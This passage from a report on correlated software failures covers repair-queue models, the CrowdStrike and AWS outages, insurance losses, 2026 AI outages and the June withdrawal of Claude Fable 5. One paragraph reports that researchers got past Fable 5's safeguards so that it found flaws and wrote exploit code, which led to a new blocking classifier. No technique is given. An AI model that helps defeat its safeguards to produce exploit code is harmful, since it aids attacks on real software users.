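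Schneier also argues that one system run by experts is safer than two run by people who know each less well. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) had made a related objection soon after the original report, that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both.

A shared system has a further advantage, which is that one correction can protect everybody. Finding and repairing a flaw costs about the same whether the software has a thousand users or a million. A repair is therefore worth making if

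**users × expected loss per user > cost of the repair.**

This has the same form as the attacker's condition, so a large user base helps defenders as well as attackers.

Which side gains more depends on how much an attack costs. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 firms could expect to lose $250 to an attack. Suppose a repair costs $150,000. If all the firms share one model, the repair prevents $250,000 in losses and is worth making. If they split equally among four models with separate flaws, each group can expect to lose only $62,500, so none of the four repairs is worth making. The flaws do no harm if an attack costs $100,000 to prepare, because no group is worth attacking. If an attack costs $50,000, all four groups are worth attacking and the firms lose $250,000 in total, which is $100,000 more than the repair to a single shared model would have cost.

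So a new customer also helps the others by making repairs more affordable, but only if the provider makes those repairs. A liability cap may discourage it from doing so.

In 2003, protection from software flaws also depended on users installing patches. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, but many people had not installed the patch. Geer and colleagues counted 39 mandatory patches by mid-September that year, about one every six days. Many ordinary users didn't understand the patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid that installing them would break something.

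### The repair queue

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, asked when a firm should run two kinds of software on its own network. In their model, attacks on the first kind arrive at a rate a, and attacks on the second at a rate m × a. Some of these, at a rate c × a, exploit a flaw that both kinds share. Counting the shared attacks only once, the total rate is (1 + m − c) × a, so the chance that any given attack works on both is

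**c / (1 + m − c).**

An attack brings down some of the firm's computers that run the vulnerable software. They then queue for repair, like the firms waiting for specialists in the earlier example, and the firm loses money for as long as each computer is down.

A simplified version shows how diversity shortens the queue. Suppose a firm has 100 computers and one technician, who repairs one computer an hour. Every attack brings down all the computers it can affect, and the technician clears the queue before the next attack. If y computers fail at once, the first is down for one hour, the next for two, and so on, so the total downtime is 1 + 2 + … + y, or y(y + 1)/2 hours.

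If all 100 computers run the same software and it is hit by ten attacks a year, the firm loses 10 × 5,050 = 50,500 computer-hours. If half of them run a second kind of software, which is hit by ten different attacks, there are 20 attacks a year, but each brings down only 50 computers. The firm loses 20 × 1,275 = 25,500 computer-hours. In both cases there are 1,000 failures a year, but splitting them into smaller groups roughly halves the downtime.

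An investor who buys many shares instead of one gets a steadier return but the same expected return, so ordinary diversification appeals only to people who dislike risk. Diversifying the firm's software, by contrast, lowers its average loss. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, which uses a very similar model, therefore concludes that diversity can appeal even to a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average loss.

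The gain shrinks or disappears when the assumptions change:

| How the firm runs its 100 computers | Failures a year | Computer-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| All on one system | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| Half on each of two systems, no shared flaws | 1,000 | 25,500 |
| Half on each, 4 of the 10 attacks on each work on both | 1,000 | 35,500 |
| Half on each, second system attacked three times as often | 2,000 | 51,000 |
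| Half on each, every repair takes twice as long | 1,000 | 51,000 |

Chen and colleagues proved that diversity gives a better spread of losses when attackers attack the two kinds of software at similar rates, and that more shared flaws make failures more correlated. When the rates differ, an uneven split can still help. If only a quarter of the computers run the system that is attacked three times as often, the firm in the example loses 38,250 computer-hours. The repair times in the last row reflect Schneier's worry that staff who look after two systems know each less well.

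Diversity also brings no gain when repairs don't have to queue. If the firm had 100 technicians, every failure would last one hour, and the yearly total would be 1,000 hours with either arrangement. The same is true if one repair restores every computer at once.

Finally, the savings have to exceed the cost of running two systems. If an hour of downtime costs $20 per computer, the 25,000 hours saved in the best case are worth $500,000 a year. In an exchange with Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which fly few types of aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. Most companies seem to have agreed. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that businesses were betting that diversification would cost more than it returned.

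That bet is poor evidence of what was best for society. In Chen and colleagues' model, one firm owns every computer in the queue, so it bears the whole cost of the delay and has good reason to reduce it. When separate firms share outside specialists, each bears only part of that cost. Similarly, an airline whose fleet is grounded counts its own lost revenue but not all of the harm to stranded passengers.

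### What carries over to hosted AI models

The Air Force workshop briefly discussed thin clients, simple computers that leave most of the work to distant data centres. This arrangement is close to that of today's hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. Schneider reported that nobody had yet connected hundreds of thousands or millions of thin clients to a few data centres, so little was known about the risks.

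The argument about shared flaws applies well to foundation models. Even different models invent many of the same package names, so c in Chen and colleagues' model is above zero. Finding out how far above zero requires testing whether different models fail differently.

Central repair works better than it did in 2003. When a provider corrects a hosted model, the correction reaches every customer without installation, so a six-month delay like the one before Slammer is avoidable. People who run open models on their own computers still have to install the corrected version themselves. But correcting a model is less precise than correcting a line of code. Retraining one small model to invent fewer package names also halved its score on a programming test.

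Birman and Schneider's automatic diversity is less useful for models. Moving a program around in memory changes where its code and data are stored but not what it computes, so a model that invents a package name would still invent the same one.

The repair queue mostly disappears during an outage, because one repair by the provider restores service for all its customers. Splitting customers among providers makes each outage smaller but does not reduce average downtime unless customers can switch to another model while they wait. After an attack, there is a queue again because each victim has to remove malware, change passwords and find out what the attacker took, and help for that may be scarce.

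The biggest difference between Microsoft's dominance and a shared AI model is that worms could spread from one Windows computer to the next. A deployer harmed by a model's error does not normally infect other deployers, so an attacker has to reach each victim separately, even if the same trick works on all of them. Gorman's 43% threshold concerned cascades through a network, so it cannot be used to judge how large a model provider can safely become. Errors can still spread when people copy them, as happened with the invented package react-codeshift, but they spread more slowly than a worm that needs no human help.

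Lock-in also looks weaker, since about half of the American businesses in Ramp's records that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. But using two models within one firm differs from having different firms use different models. If both models can reach the same files, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them, as in a trust attack. Using two models protects the firm only if it can keep working with one when the other fails, and if breaking into one does not give the attacker access to everything.

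## The CrowdStrike and AWS outages

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power from its data centres, disrupted apps and websites for about 15 hours. The products that failed were not foundation models, but both suppliers' contracts limit what customers can recover in much the same way as AI providers' contracts do, and both outages have published loss estimates.

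### One missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a serious error crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the software small files that describe new threats, and in July 2024 it sent them to all customers at once.

Sologic, a company that teaches fault analysis, explains that Falcon's definition of one kind of threat listed 21 inputs, while the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because earlier files accepted any value for the last input. The July 19 file required Falcon to read the 21st input, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike's checking program had validated a different set of inputs from the one Falcon received, and that the company had no test that would have caught the problem.

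CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Most of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to restart each one and delete the file by hand. This created a repair queue like the one in Chen and colleagues' model. By July 29, the number of Windows computers online with Falcon was about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was practically complete after ten days.

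The figure of 8.5 million affected machines, repeated in The Express Tribune's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over July outage that caused major flight disruptions* (2024), came from Microsoft, which said they made up less than 1% of all Windows machines. But Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list and about three quarters of the top healthcare companies and banks. A failure at a supplier with a small share of all computers can therefore disrupt most of an industry.

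### The $5.4 billion estimate and the insured part

The headline estimate of $5.4 billion comes from Parametrix, a company that models and insures technology outages. It covers lost revenue and extra expenses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average of $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, $1.94 billion, followed by financial companies with $1.15 billion and airlines with $860 million, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

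Parametrix published these figures within a week, so they are modeled estimates, not counts of actual losses. They can be roughly checked against the airlines' own reports. Delta puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo, and United puts its insured loss at $113.7 million. These add up to about $614 million, so $860 million for all the airlines is plausible. The average is misleading, though, because Delta alone reports more than half of the total.

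Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many large companies had policies with low limits and high retentions (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before insurance starts). CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion across the cyber insurance market. CIO Dive notes that this could make the outage the market's worst single loss in 20 years.

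United Airlines had a retention of $50 million and up to $200 million of cover above it, bought in layers from several insurers, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). By United's figures, it bears the first $50 million of its CrowdStrike loss and the insurers owe the other $63.7 million, or 56% of the total. Parametrix expected insurance to cover a much smaller share of losses across the Fortune 500 as a whole.

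One insurer, Homesite, refuses to pay its $5 million. The dispute is partly about $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, cash and travel credits for stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments, while Homesite says many were made out of goodwill. Homesite's coverage begins only after the other insurers have paid $45 million. Without the passenger payments, United's claim above the retention would be $43.2 million, and Homesite would owe nothing.

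Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from others and counted that money towards the $50 million retention when it should have subtracted it from the claim (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). If Homesite is right, United bore less than $50 million of the losses itself. The two companies sued each other in July 2026, two years after the outage.

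### What customers recovered from CrowdStrike

Delta has the largest known claim against CrowdStrike. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued in October 2024, accusing CrowdStrike of releasing an untested update. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike filed its own suit to hold Delta to the limits in their contract. The 2022 contract caps liability and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Fortune (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability to Delta below $10 million, or less than 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost.

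To get around the cap, Delta has to show more than an ordinary mistake. Georgia law generally does not let a contract excuse gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue that claim, along with one for computer trespass, meaning unauthorized access to its computers. The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasizes the claims Delta lost, including product liability and deceptive practices, and suggests that the cap will limit any damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike also expects to owe single-digit millions at most.

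The ruling decided only which claims could go ahead. In its accounts for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Even without a cap, a court would have to decide how much of the loss Delta caused itself. United cancelled about 1,600 flights after the same update, less than a quarter as many as Delta. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta had outdated systems and turned down help. Delta's chief executive answered that the airline relied on Windows more than its rivals did, and that CrowdStrike had offered only free advice. The US government has closed its investigation into why Delta took so long to recover, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

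Passengers have had no success against CrowdStrike, with which they had no contract. Several sued for negligence on behalf of everyone whose flight the outage delayed or cancelled. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal judge in Texas had dismissed the case because the Airline Deregulation Act bars state-law claims that relate to airline services. The judge applied the bar to a software company, although Congress included it to prevent differing state rules for airlines. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. Passengers may do better against the airline they paid. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reports that a federal judge has allowed some of their claims against Delta.

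CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists expenses from the outage, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025, $117.7 million in the next year and $18.1 million in the following quarter, for a total of $196 million. That is less than 4% of what the Fortune 500 is thought to have lost, and little of it seems to have gone to victims. CrowdStrike describes the expenses it expects as mainly legal and professional fees, and calls its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and fully covered by its insurers. The total excludes the extra products, longer subscriptions and discounts it also gave customers, and the discounts benefit only those who stay.

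CrowdStrike lost few customers after its outage. It says it kept a high share of its existing business, although new sales took longer to close. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reported revenue growth of 28% and an agreement to buy another security company for $43.9 billion. Fear of losing customers may still make a supplier careful before an accident.

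### The empty address record at AWS

The AWS outage began with a failure in the domain name system (DNS), which programs use to look up a service's numerical address by name. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how the addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, disappeared in one of AWS's most important groups of data centres.

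One program at AWS writes plans for which addresses the DynamoDB database should use, and another puts them into effect, running as three copies so that the work continues if one fails. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, one copy fell far behind. A second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its outdated one, which the second copy deleted as too old. That left DynamoDB with no addresses in the region. The database was still running, but programs could not find it. The automatic system could not repair the empty record, and engineers needed almost three hours to restore it by hand.

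Other parts of AWS took longer to recover. The system that starts new virtual servers uses DynamoDB to store records of its physical machines. When the database came back, so many of those records needed renewing at once that the system could not keep up. Later, automatic health checks wrongly took working servers out of use. AWS took about 15 hours in total to return everything to normal.

Companies that avoided the Virginia region could still depend on it. Customers who used Redshift, another AWS database, in other parts of the world could not log in by one common method for about an hour and a half, because Redshift sent a request to Virginia to check their identity. Other companies depended on the region through a supplier. Customers of British banks, owners of internet-connected mattresses and users of Perplexity, an AI search engine, all had trouble on the same day. A list of a company's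 direct suppliers would not show all of these connections.

Under the standard contract, AWS customers' only remedy for downtime is a service credit, which is a discount on a later bill. For DynamoDB, the credit is 10% of the month's charge if the service was available for between 99% and 99.99% of the month, and 25% if it was available for between 95% and 99%. The failure lasted about 172 of October's 44,640 minutes, so availability was about 99.6% and the credit was 10%. The credit is based on the customer's bill, not its losses. Suppose an online shop pays $20,000 a month for DynamoDB and lost $10,000 an hour in sales for 15 hours. It would get a $2,000 credit for a $150,000 loss, and only if it filed a claim.

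### How insurers estimate an outage

CyberCube estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million, a 15-fold range even though the outage's length and cause were already known. Parametrix estimated the direct losses of American companies, insured or not, at $500 million to $650 million. Unless losses outside the US were large, the top of CyberCube's range would mean that insurance covered nearly all the losses, so a figure well below it is more likely.

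Much of the uncertainty comes from the waiting period, the number of hours a service must be down before a policy pays. Eight to twelve hours is common. In a simple model, the insurer's payment to each firm is

**(hours of outage − waiting period) × loss per hour,**

or nothing if the outage is shorter than the waiting period. The modeller subtracts any retention, applies the policy's limit and adds up the payments to all insured firms that depend on the failed supplier.

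Suppose 1,000 insured firms each lose $10,000 an hour. A 15-hour outage costs them $150 million. Insurers pay $70 million if the policies have an eight-hour waiting period and $30 million if they have a twelve-hour one. If half of the firms recover after three hours, when the database comes back, those payments fall by half. But some policies pay from the first hour once an outage has outlasted the waiting period. Under those policies, insurers would pay the full $150 million if all 1,000 firms were down for 15 hours. A modeller needs to know how long each firm was down and the terms of its policy, and neither is public.

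An early public example of such a model is *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide. Using data on 12.4 million American businesses, it estimated that a three-to-six-day US outage at a leading cloud provider would cost businesses $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. Insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion of that, or about a fifth. Parametrix arrived at a similar share for the CrowdStrike outage six years later, when the cyber insurance market was considerably larger.

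CyberCube's current model works on the same principle but uses a more detailed record of which companies rely on which suppliers. It can simulate the failure of a single supplier and apply the terms of the policies an insurer has sold. The main weakness is still the list of dependent firms. Counting only direct AWS customers in Virginia leaves out the Redshift users elsewhere, but counting every AWS customer includes many that noticed no disruption.

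### Losses further down the supply chain

None of these estimates includes what the failed firms' own customers lost. The best evidence on those losses comes from the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, in which Russian military hackers inserted destructive software into an update of a Ukrainian tax program. The software spread through the networks of multinational companies that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and wiped their computers.

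In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied companies that bought from these victims but were not infected themselves. They identified these customers in a database of supply relationships, then compared the change in their profits with the change at similar firms that did not buy from a victim. The difference is the effect of the attack, if the two groups' profits would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

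The customers' combined profits fell by an estimated $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the infected firms reported losing. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Many got through by drawing on cash and bank credit lines, and afterwards they were more likely to replace the infected supplier.

Multiplying the CrowdStrike or AWS losses by four would be wrong, because NotPetya disrupted some companies for weeks, while a customer with a few days' stock may hardly notice a 15-hour outage. Some of the $7.3 billion may also have gone to competitors, which would make it a loss to the customers but not to the economy. The same is true of fares from passengers who switched from Delta to another airline. But the finding about alternative suppliers suggests that a failure shared by a whole industry could be worse, because Maersk's customers could still use shipping companies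 that NotPetya had not hit.

### Who bore the losses

The figures below come from different methods and cover different groups of companies, so they don't add up to a total for each event.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 | NotPetya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the faulty or hijacked software | $196 million in net expenses by April 2026, plus discounts | Credits, typically 10% of a month's DynamoDB bill | No estimate |
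| Firms that failed | About $4.3 to $4.9 billion for the Fortune 500 after insurance | Most of the $500 to $650 million for US firms, unless insured losses were near the top of the range | $1.8 billion before insurance |
| Insurers | $540 million to $1.08 billion for the Fortune 500 | $38 to $581 million | Paid some claims after long disputes over whether the attack was an act of war |
| Those firms' customers and third parties | No overall estimate | No estimate | $7.3 billion for business customers |

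The last row is the most important for deciding whether these failures are externalities, but it has the fewest figures. United recorded spending $20.4 million on meals, hotels, transport and credits for more than 200,000 stranded passengers, or at most about $100 each. Nobody has estimated the value of the time they lost. The gap in the evidence is more serious for hospitals, because the $1.94 billion figure for healthcare companies covers their revenue and expenses but not any harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

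Unlike the firms whose systems failed, the passengers and patients had no chance to bargain with the suppliers over the liability cap or the price.

### What the suppliers changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check the number of inputs before reading them. It also began releasing threat files in stages, so that a faulty one reaches only the first group, and gave customers some control over when the files arrive. The company says in *Channel File 291 Incident* that the same fault cannot recur. Microsoft has since been working with security companies on ways to run their products outside the Windows kernel, so that a product can crash without crashing the computer.

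AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it fixed the error that let one copy undo another's work. It also promised to limit how many servers the health checks can remove at once, and to test how the system that starts servers recovers from a large backlog.

The burden of these measures looks small next to the losses. Releasing an update in stages takes some engineering and a few hours' delay, and it was already common practice for other software in 2024. The drawback for security products is that customers who receive the update last wait longer for protection against a new attack. Some customers also have to receive it first, and if every customer with a choice asks for the later group, the first group will consist of those who never changed the setting.

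## Outages and withdrawals of AI models in 2026

Hosted AI models fail often, though usually for less time than AWS did. OpenAI (2026) publishes write-ups of outages on its status page, and the monitoring service Pulsetic (2026) keeps copies of Anthropic's status updates. The table lists some outages they recorded in summer 2026.

| Date | Service | Length | Cause or extent | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
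| June 2 | ChatGPT, Codex, API | 2 h 15 min | Slow or rejected requests | OpenAI |
| June 16 | Claude | About 2 h | About 10% of requests failed at first | Pulsetic |
| July 14 | ChatGPT website | 40 min | A routing change overloaded some servers | OpenAI |
| July 19 | ChatGPT, some of Codex | 57 min | Cloud maintenance reduced capacity | OpenAI |
| July 23 | ChatGPT, Codex, API | 6 h 42 min | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong | OpenAI |
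| July 25 | ChatGPT, Codex, API | Two periods, the second 34 min | Incompatible settings | OpenAI |
| July 29 | Claude | 2 h 46 min | Errors on several models, rated critical | Pulsetic |
| July 30 | ChatGPT | 1 h 27 min | Too little computing capacity | OpenAI |
| August 19 | ChatGPT | 29 min | Incompatible settings blocked sign-ins | OpenAI |
| August 24 | Claude | 2 h 46 min | Errors on several models | Pulsetic |

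OpenAI's five outages in July lasted more than ten hours in total, or about 1.4% of the month. Most customers probably had less downtime than that, because each outage affected only some users. The July 30 outage did not affect the API, which deployers' software uses to call a model. OpenAI warns that its availability figures are averages across all models and types of customer, so a particular deployer's availability may be higher or lower.

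The longest of these outages, on July 23, started at a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure. During routine network maintenance, the maintenance system wrongly extended the work to extra devices, cutting off traffic in and out of a region. The supplier reversed the change after about three and a half hours. Its automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then began blocking legitimate traffic in more regions, which prolonged the outage by another three hours. OpenAI's write-up did not name the supplier, so deployers could not tell from it whether their backup providers used the same one.

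A provider's failures also affect the customers of its deployers. GitHub's *Disruption with Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several providers, had trouble with one Claude model on June 8. Copilot had trouble with another Claude model on July 30. GitHub attributed both incidents to an "upstream model provider". The table lists no Claude outage on either date, so it understates how often customers had problems.

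### The morning of September 3

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times below are in Pacific time and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (all 2026).

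| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., then more errors | A routing error |

The three outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes. OpenAI marked its incident as resolved at 9:55 a.m., according to Pulsetic. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage. As of September 4, there was no public confirmation of a common cause.

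The evidence for a link between the Claude and Grok outages is good but circumstantial. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that use its computers (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic is one of those partners. It rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). Claude's users received "overloaded" errors (IsDown, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). A sudden loss of computers would produce such errors, but so would a surge in demand or a fault in Anthropic's own systems.

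SpaceXAI did not name the partners or say which of its data centres had failed. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, and Anthropic also relies on other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. WIRED reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI blamed an outside company.

Chance is a reasonable explanation for the overlap between the ChatGPT and Claude outages, but a much weaker one for the Claude and Grok outages starting within seven minutes of each other. If Grok has five outages a month at random times, as many as OpenAI described for July, the chance that one starts within seven minutes of a given Claude outage is 5 × 14 minutes out of the 44,640 in the month, or about 1 in 640. If ChatGPT has five outages a month averaging two hours each, the chance that at least one overlaps with a given three-hour Claude outage is about 1 in 30. Outages probably cluster in busy hours, which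 makes both coincidences more likely than these estimates.

The Claude and Grok outages could also have caused ChatGPT's, even if the three services shared no supplier. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation that Claude and Grok users switched to ChatGPT as a backup and overloaded it. In its explanation, OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error and did not mention extra demand.

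Because Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceX, a deployer using Claude with Grok as its backup may depend on SpaceX's data centres for both. Google also has a computing deal with SpaceX, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Bloomberg. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX can end Anthropic's deal early, with enough notice, if computing power becomes very scarce. A rival's business decision could therefore reduce the computing power available to Claude even without an outage.

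### The June withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available that day through Anthropic's API and cloud services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

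At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that the Commerce Department sent it.

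Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. Such controls could have kept the models available to Americans, although a company's foreign engineers would still have lost access.

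Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It also says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

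The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before the order, returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, about 19 days after its withdrawal, and to the cloud services later.

Deployers had no notice of the withdrawal. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot on June 12, apologised, and said that other Claude models still worked. By contrast, when GitHub announced on July 31 that it would retire six models, it gave users a month's notice and named at least one substitute for each. The software company Cosmic also offered Fable 5 to its customers. Spiro (2026) claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that the withdrawal did not put these customers' integrations at risk, but the article also promotes Cosmic's product.

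Security teams had more to lose because they were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws that other models might miss. More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Google, wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

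Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It does so more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A deployer that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had to test it again in July.

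The withdrawal affected every customer because the provider controls the hosted model centrally, which also lets it correct the model for everyone at once. Nothing was technically broken, so engineers could not restore service by repairing a server or moving traffic. Changing provider may not remove this risk either, because two providers with separate data centres can still be subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

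### What customers got back

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) says that they had to cancel by June 20, so customers who wanted to wait for the model's return got nothing. The offer was more generous than Anthropic's usual policy, since the article notes that the company's support documents describe payments as non-refundable unless its terms provide otherwise.

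When Fable 5 returned, many paying subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance at no extra charge until July 7. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that Anthropic had first promised a longer period. After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). Subscribers may have had little right to the period first promised, since Anthropic's terms for promotional offers allow it to change, suspend or end an offer at any time.

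Like AWS's service credits, refunds of fees would cover little of the loss. On a $20 monthly subscription, a refund would be about 8 cents for a three-hour outage and less than $13 for 19 days. A deployer that pays by use has even less to reclaim, because it pays little or nothing for requests the model never answers. A contract that promises a level of availability is more useful if that level is measured on the deployer's own requests, since a provider's average can be high while one model is down.

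### What a fallback model can replace

A deployer can protect itself with a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable. In June, an older Claude model was enough to keep most products running. An older Claude model might not have been enough on September 3, because IsDown lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the models with errors. Grok failed at almost the same time. ChatGPT worked for the first 80 minutes and then failed for some users. An open model on the deployer's own computers could have kept running through both events, but only if the deployer had enough hardware.

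Fallbacks are also less reliable when everyone needs them at once. If Anthropic failed and all its customers moved to OpenAI and Google, those two would have to serve about 2.4 times their usual business, based on Menlo Ventures' spending shares. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of requests, and many customers would wait rather than switch. But OpenAI ran out of capacity for some ChatGPT conversations on July 30 without any such rush. Each deployer that switches slows the service for the others, just as the firms waiting for the same repair specialists delay one another.

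A second model can usually take over simple work, such as summarising a document or sorting emails, with small changes to the instructions. AI agents, which call other programs to search files or run code, are harder to move to another model because their developers adjust the instructions and limits to suit a particular one. GitHub found that Fable 5 made relatively few of these calls. If an agent's call limit is set to suit Fable 5, another model may reach the limit before finishing the job.

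Data-handling terms may differ too. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. GitHub noted that the other Claude models in Copilot had no such requirement. A deployer that has promised its customers that no provider will keep their data can't switch to Fable 5 in an emergency without breaking that promise.

Safety tests are the hardest part to replace, because one model's results are little evidence of how another will perform. The firm whose software drafts discharge letters for hospitals would have to test its main and fallback models separately. If reviewers check 3,000 letters from the main model and find no dangerous error, the firm can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous errors is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing the same for the fallback takes another 3,000 letters. At five minutes a letter, that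 is 250 hours of work, all of it needed before an outage. The firm should repeat at least some of the testing whenever either provider changes its model.

Few deployers will want to pay for that much testing of a model they hardly use. Limiting the fallback's tasks is cheaper. During an outage, the software could produce only a rough draft and require a doctor to check every dose. The hospital would work more slowly for a few hours, but patients would not depend on a model that nobody had tested for the job.

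## Whether different models fail differently

A diversity mandate protects users from model errors only if the models it spreads them across make different mistakes. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as when models from four providers invented the same 104 package names.

Suppose two models each fail in a share p of cases, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both fail in the same case is

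**p² + ρp(1 − p).**

If two models each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about 2.6% of cases, more than ten times as often.

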